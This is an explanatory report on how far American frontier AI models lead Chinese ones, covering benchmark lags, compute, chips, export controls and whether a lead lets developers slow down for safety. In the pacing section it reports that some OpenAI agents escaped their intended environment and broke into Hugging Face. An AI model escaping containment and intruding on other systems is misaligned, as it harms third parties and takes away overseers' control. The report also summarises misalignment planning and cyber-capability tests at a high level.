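# Who leads in frontier AI, and whether a lead makes developers slow down for safety

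## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current ones write software, work on scientific research problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies can build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Both governments describe AI as a competition between the two countries, and the Trump administration titled its AI strategy "Winning the Race".

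In 2026, senior people at the leading companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, warned that AI was advancing faster than they could make it safe, and called for ways to slow down. The usual reply is that whoever slows down gives up the lead. Whether that is true depends partly on what a lead is, and people use the word for several different things.

### Some basic terms

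Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. Capability has risen with compute for more than a decade, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, attributes most of the past gains to using more of it. Performance improves roughly predictably as compute and data grow, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Suppose each step takes three times as much compute as the one before. A developer with nine times its rival's compute would then be two steps ahead. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so analysts often speak of effective compute, which counts a doubling of efficiency the same as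 a doubling of chips.

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods to certain countries. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies can therefore still use restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

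Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities at much lower cost. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation is one form of fast-following, which covers all the ways a follower gains from the leader's work. A follower can also use published ideas, steal from the leader, or wait months and buy specialised training data for much less.

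Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Customers pay for access to a proprietary model but don't get a copy. Open weights help a model spread, but anyone with a copy can also remove its safeguards.

### The main developers

As of late 2026, three American companies lead frontier AI: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models but are somewhat behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch them.

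China's AI developers include technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance) and a group of startups, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek is the best-known startup. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said the training had cost just $6 million, and the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Mint's *America versus China* lists DeepSeek's main open-weight competitors in China as Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Most Chinese developers still publish their best models as open weights, though Anthropic sees a move towards keeping the strongest ones proprietary.

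### Four meanings of "lead"

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks anyone who talks about leading in AI to say on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Most people who say that the United States is ahead mean that American companies have better models. Analysts usually express this lead as the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower matching it. By that measure, the best Chinese models are some months behind.

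A country can also lead in inputs, meaning the chips, money and researchers that go into models. The American advantage in inputs is much larger than the gap between models suggests. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that compute is the real American edge and that a few months of research progress matter less. He expects chips to become more useful as AI improves, because once AI systems do research themselves, whoever has more compute can run more of them, and more of their experiments, at the same time. The lead in inputs can be larger than the lead in models because a follower that is short of chips may stay close by fast-following, as long as there is someone to follow.

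Then there is use. A country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces put a slightly weaker model to work everywhere may gain more than one whose better model sits idle. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two governments as holding different theories of how the competition is won. Washington is betting on the most capable models, and Beijing on rapid adoption at home and on exports of cheap, good-enough technology. Anthropic, which ranks model intelligence first, concedes that faster adoption could let China overcome a deficit in intelligence. (It splits use into domestic adoption and global distribution, and adds a front that it calls resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy.)

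The last meaning is influence over rules and standards. The US strategy document, which Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes and criticises, asserts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". JPMorganChase sees China pursuing the same influence by becoming the preferred supplier of AI infrastructure in much of the developing world. Such influence comes from having widely used AI at least as much as from having the best model.

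Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian complains that debate in Washington lumps them together, so that China's large electricity supply or its success in spreading AI is treated as evidence that its models are about to catch up. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks many of these strengths have little bearing on progress at the frontier.

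### Whose lead, and in which models?

The United States' lead over China is the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese one. That lead can be wide even when no American company is far ahead of its American rivals. A company might be one month ahead of its closest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it slows down alone, it can lose only one month before the rival passes it. It can use the other six only if its American rivals slow down too. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, therefore wants the frontier companies of democratic countries to agree on common limits, as he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

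Outsiders also see only some of the models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In April, Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Most comparisons between countries use release dates. American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk thinks these comparisons understate the American lead. Developers can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

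### Pacing, pausing and delaying a release

People who want AI to slow down are asking for different things. One is pacing, which means deliberately developing AI below the maximum possible speed, without stopping. The term comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, not to impose a slowdown immediately. A government might pace development by capping the compute used for it or by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research.

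A pause is a temporary stop to developing more capable models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, after some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects pausing as a general policy, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

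A release delay means holding back a finished model for testing while development continues.

A hypothetical example shows what a developer gives up with each way of slowing down. Developer A is six months ahead of developer B. Both normally advance at the same speed and release each model as soon as it is ready. If we measure capability in months of progress at that speed, A starts at 6 and B at 0. For the next six months, A slows down in one of the three ways, and B carries on as before.

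| What A does | A's best model | A's best released model | B's best model | A's actual lead | Lead the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pacing, at half speed | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Pause | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Release delay of six months | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The pause uses up the whole lead, and pacing uses up half. The release delay doesn't reduce A's lead in capability, but customers now see two equally good products, so A will probably lose sales. The safety benefit is also narrower. A has more time to test a model before the public gets it, but it keeps accumulating stronger models inside the company, where an accident like the one at OpenAI can still happen.

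All of this assumes that B's speed doesn't depend on A. If B learns from the models A releases, a delay by A slows B down too, so A may do better than in the table. But if B speeds up because it sees a chance to overtake, A does worse.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Who leads matters here because of the claim that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. A developer six months ahead could spend three of those months testing and repairing its models and still be in front, while a developer level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* presents the view of Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. In Amodei's view, democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their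 lead, which is why he wants it to be as large as possible. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models sooner with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The same idea exists for companies. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts the options by how much political will each requires. (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.) In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company has no such help and uses its own lead of two to nine months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of more detailed planning for Plan C, describes a company that keeps building until its models can do both AI research and safety research, then pauses for most of its lead, keeping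 a little in reserve. The company waits until then because stronger models can do more safety work during the pause.

Amodei says that Anthropic has already made sacrifices of this kind, giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. He also says that a leading company has more power to get its competitors to adopt safer practices, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

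The rival claim is that developers lose a lead or race to extend it, and never use it to slow down for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the simplest version in September 2026, saying that the United States cannot pause because China won't. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". That is close to the upper end of what Greenblatt would have a company use for safety under Plan C. Greenblatt means a company's lead and Sacks a country's, but they clearly also disagree about whether to use a lead to slow down.

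Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer, though they could readily say how to widen the lead, with tighter export controls and measures against distillation. If no lead is ever sufficient, she argues, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of racing each other to build superintelligence. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* repeats a warning from the planning for Plan C that, in practice, companies will probably push capabilities past the point where they are supposed to pause under the plan.

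## How far ahead are the best American models?

The most widely cited estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months. Other figures from 2026 range from 3 percent to 18 months. They differ mainly because people compare different models on different tests and convert scores into time in different ways.

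### From test scores to months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. No benchmark stays useful for long, because weak models all score near zero when it is new and hard, and strong models all score near 100 percent a year or two later. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B were both tested on some benchmarks, and B and C on others, Epoch can statistically estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, which puts A and C on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

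The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests models from both countries with a similar method, which it borrowed from the study of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. CAISI fits θ and δ to the record of successes and failures, then scales the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its spring 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times those of V4 Pro.

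To convert the gap from points to months, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score on a given day and finds the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch calculates it for every day and averages the results. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

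Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, came out on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3 came out, when it raised the American record from 156.2 to 158.6. The day before Kimi K3's release, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points, and the lag by the same rule was 7.1 months. Kimi K3 therefore cut the lag by almost three months.

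The lag then started growing again, as it does by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrives. No Chinese model that Epoch had scored by 1 September beat Kimi K3, and the lag was back to almost six months. People can therefore make the lag look small or large by choosing whether to quote it just after a Chinese release or just before one. Rankings also shift with new releases. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported in September that newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

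The scores are also uncertain by a few points. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so if we hold the American scores fixed, the lag at launch could have been anywhere from just under three months to just over five.

### A bigger gap in points isn't always a longer lag

The rate at which the index's best score rises gives a quick way to convert points to months. Epoch found that this score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a hypothetical model 8 points behind the leader is about 8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months behind.

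The shortcut works as long as the leader's score rises steadily, but sometimes it jumps. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record from 169 to 174. Epoch's trend line from September had projected about 168 for that week, and the new score was at the very top of the range Epoch thought likely. Suppose our follower has 161 points, a score the leader passed seven months earlier.

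| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag by the shortcut | Lag by matching dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the release | 169 | 161 | 8 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Day of the release | 174 | 161 | 13 | 11 months | 7 months |

The lag by matching dates is still seven months, because neither the follower's score nor the date on which the leader passed 161 has changed. This lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach 174. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, it will need about 11 months, and the lag by matching dates will grow only gradually to reflect the jump. A leader deciding how long it can slow down without losing its lead would want to know how long the follower will need to catch up to its present level, which nobody can measure in advance.

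### Why the published figures disagree

Several other figures circulated in 2026. Stanford University's annual AI Index compared scores directly, as did the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and Epoch AI each compared closed models with open-weight ones. After evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave an estimate at a Harvard forum, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). President Trump has given a much larger estimate.

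| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Closed and open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | American models and GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
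| Stanford AI Index | American and Chinese scores, 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3 percent |
| Jake Sullivan | The two countries at the frontier, October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Donald Trump | The two countries | 12 to 18 months |

The percentages look small next to the months, but they can describe the same gap. If one model has ten times another's odds of solving any task, the weaker one might solve 9 percent of the tasks on a hard test and the stronger one 50 percent. On an easy test, they would solve 91 and 99 percent. The difference in capability is the same, but the gap in scores is 41 points on the hard test and 8 on the easy one. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure compares a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The firm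 found that the gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. The percentages alone don't show whether China was catching up fast or whether the gap shrank partly because the top models were running out of questions they could still get wrong.

Comparing closed models with open-weight ones is almost the same as comparing the United States with China, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Epoch's rule was more generous in that study. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six. (The average gap was 8 points, which the shortcut would turn into seven months.)

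Two groups can agree on how capable a model is and still get lags about two months apart, because they count from different dates. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and the two are less than a point apart on Epoch's index. CAISI puts V4 Pro's lag at a little over eight months, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch's rule gives six and a half months, because it counts from when an American model clearly beat that level, which GPT-5 Pro did in October.

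Sullivan said the American advantage "nets out" to about six months and credited it largely to chips, but he gave no calculation. His figure is close to the measured lags. Trump's is longer than any lag Epoch or CAISI measured in 2026. On Epoch's index, the gap between public models was last that long in spring 2024.

### Models that outsiders can't test

The measured figures cover only models that the public or a government tester can access, so they leave out the ones that American companies keep internal. This distorts the measured lag only if developers in one country hold their models back longer than developers in the other. If both sides held their models back for three months, the measured lag would still be right.

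ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average to allow for that difference, bringing it to nine months. That is one analyst's estimate, but Anthropic's Mythos shows that the effect can be large. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that Anthropic finished training the model in January 2026, started using it internally in February, and released Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos in August, four months after Mythos Preview came out but seven months after Mythos finished training. Anthropic has also said that it has better models it hasn't released.

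Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If such delays became normal in China, the correction would be smaller.

### Models tuned to the tests

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train their models on material that resembles the best-known benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, found a gap of eight months.

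The difference is clear on individual tests. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. All the leading models get close to full marks on these tests, so the scores are no longer much help in judging which is ahead. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 78. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them.

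Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes tuning to benchmarks as common across the industry, not just in China, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. This distorts the comparison between countries only if one side does it more. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do it more, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and it warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

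The gap can still show in results on tests the developer chose. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By the blogger scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Claude Fable 5, then the strongest public model, on only 12.

### The lag depends on the skill

An average across benchmarks also hides large differences between kinds of work. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) went further, saying Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Its evidence was that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. That is an achievement in one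 commercially important skill, but on Epoch's broader index Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

The evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as good as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, so Z.ai was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. But a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at the most dangerous tasks. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models built attacks that let them run any code they liked for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 built no such attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models,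 although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 fit the same pattern. The model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws in code (84.5 percent to 83.8) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 percent to 78). So even within cybersecurity, China could be far behind or not behind at all, depending on the skill. Governments worried about a particular danger need to know the lag for the relevant skill, and the seven-month average is a poor substitute for that.

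### How far apart are the American companies?

The table uses the same index to compare companies. It gives each company's best score among the models Epoch had scored by 1 September 2026, and its lag at the end of August under Epoch's date-matching rule.

| Company | Best model | Score | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | None (within one point) |
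| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 6 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7 months |

The differences among the lower six are within the margin of error, and Google's entry comes from its series of smaller models. Still, the American lead over China at that point came from only two companies. Google, xAI and Meta had released nothing clearly better than the best Chinese model.

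The gap between the top two developers has been short or too small to measure. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the record in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. At the end of May 2026, Anthropic's best public model was about a month behind OpenAI's by Epoch's rule. In June, Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic ahead by less than a point. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November and beat the previous record by five points, but eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

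Unreleased models could change this ranking too, and each company can only guess how good its rival's are. But on the public evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI are each about half a year ahead of the best Chinese developer and almost level with each other.

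## Who has the chips, money, electricity and researchers?

Test scores measure existing models, so to judge who will build the best ones next, analysts look at chips, money, electricity and researchers. The United States has far more chips and money than China, which has much more electricity and, by at least one count, slightly more of the top researchers.

Most analysts rank chips as the most important of these resources. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that a lead in compute tends to reinforce itself, because the experiments that produce better methods also need compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese developer can therefore gather enough chips to train one very good model even though China has far fewer than the United States for everything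 else, and test scores won't show that gap.

### Why the published ratios differ

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3.5:1 to about 50:1. One of the best known, 16:1, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Most of the figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
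| 6 to 1 | National totals in 2025 (77 percent and 12 percent) | RAND |
| 9 to 1 | National totals in 2026 | Parrack |
| 11 to 1 | National totals if the US tightens its controls | A study that Anthropic cites |
| 16 to 1 | Top American and top Chinese developers, including chips rented abroad | IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk |
| 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

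The two largest ratios compare the chips that each side makes, and the others compare the chips that each side can use. China makes few AI chips but uses many American ones. IFP expects US-designed chips to supply about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Parrack's two figures can both be true if American compute is spread over more companies. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. If one American developer has 14 of the 90 and one Chinese developer has 4 of the 10, the United States has 9 times as much compute as China, but the American developer has 3.5 times as much as the Chinese one.

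ChinaTalk describes IFP's 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries' top developers. That is more plausible than treating it as the ratio between the countries, as 80,000 Hours and others do. Chip counts usually use H100-equivalents, which rate every chip by its peak speed relative to the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. IFP puts China's total at 4.6 million. Sixteen times that would be about 74 million, but all the chips Nvidia ships in 2026 will total only about 23 million. Nine times would be 41 million, which is easier to believe. IFP's ratio is still far from Parrack's 3.5 to 1, although both compare developers. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of companies, since a giant like ByteDance can afford far more chips than a startup like DeepSeek.

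The 11 to 1 ratio is a forecast that depends on policy, and Anthropic doesn't name the study behind it. A rough calculation gives the same result. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. If the 9 to 1 ratio counts that compute as China's, losing access to it would raise the ratio to 9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 11 to 1.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Anthropic quotes an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same figures, using assumptions that favour Huawei. The percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

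Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, based on how many chips Huawei can equip with memory. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful. Huawei does better on some measures, including how much data a chip can move to and from memory per dollar, which matters for running models. Its newest chip matches Nvidia's B300 on this measure, assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's chip and $40,000 for the B300. But Huawei's software is much less mature, so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

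The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half the chips will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese companies smuggled in or stockpiled before the United States banned its sale in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

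The shortage shows in Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch's researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the site could use and estimated the number of chips from that. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is 7 percent of the present capacity of Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world and is also growing.

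Chinese developers already run popular models on domestic chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That may be changing, as the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

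### Smuggled and rented chips

To estimate China's total compute, analysts have to add up the chips it makes, buys legally, smuggles in and rents abroad. Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, wide enough to change China's total by more than half.

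If ByteDance rents an American company's chips in Malaysia, an analyst could count them as Malaysian, American or Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* attributes rented chips to the user and finds that they make up about a fifth of China's compute. It estimates that they provide a larger share, a third, of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in large clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

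These estimates change quickly. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put rented chips at more than a third of the total, then lowered this to a fifth after building a new model. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's whole stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents that spring. IFP's later figure of 4.6 million is higher partly because of new chips, and probably also because IFP counted differently. Any ratio between the two countries is therefore uncertain too.

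### What American rules now allow

Companies headquartered in China need a US licence to buy advanced American AI chips, even for offices or data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

In January 2026, however, the US government loosened one restriction. It now decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful model, instead of presuming that it will refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply. To protect the domestic chip industry, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s.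 Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

The US narrowed the loophole for rented chips on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says existing providers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also generally need a licence because they might be diverted from there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

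How much compute China will lose is uncertain. ChinaTalk notes that the rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, and ByteDance, which runs TikTok, is probably the largest customer at the biggest rental sites. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Some chips already reach Chinese firms through intermediaries, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

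### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The gap in planned spending by large technology companies is smaller, at about 7.5 to 1. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. China's large technology companies can pay for data centres from their other businesses, so investment in AI companies understates what they can spend.

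Startups don't have that money to fall back on. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because the Chinese companies give their best models away.

The Chinese state makes up some of the difference. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that the state spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade, but doesn't say how much went to AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) expects such support to help but finds some of it wasteful, including the way officials allocate chips. Money also can't quickly solve a shortage of chips that China can't make in volume or legally buy.

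### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, testified to the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase. He also said that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent extra.

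American developers have a power problem. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, and he thinks energy will decide the contest. China can also use its spare power to run larger numbers of inefficient chips. But he estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, which suggests China is short of chips rather than power. Qian makes the same argument, adding that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. China's power advantage would matter more if it obtained many more chips, or if power shortages left American chips idle.

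### Researchers

About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the past decade's trend continues, China could have twice as many by 2028. China also publishes more papers in leading journals and receives nearly 70 percent of all AI patents, although these figures measure volume more than importance.

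Qian, however, sees no general brain drain from the United States to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips also makes them less attractive employers, because researchers can't test as many ideas. China probably has enough talented people to build frontier models, and its developers complain mostly about compute.

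### Do export controls hold China back?

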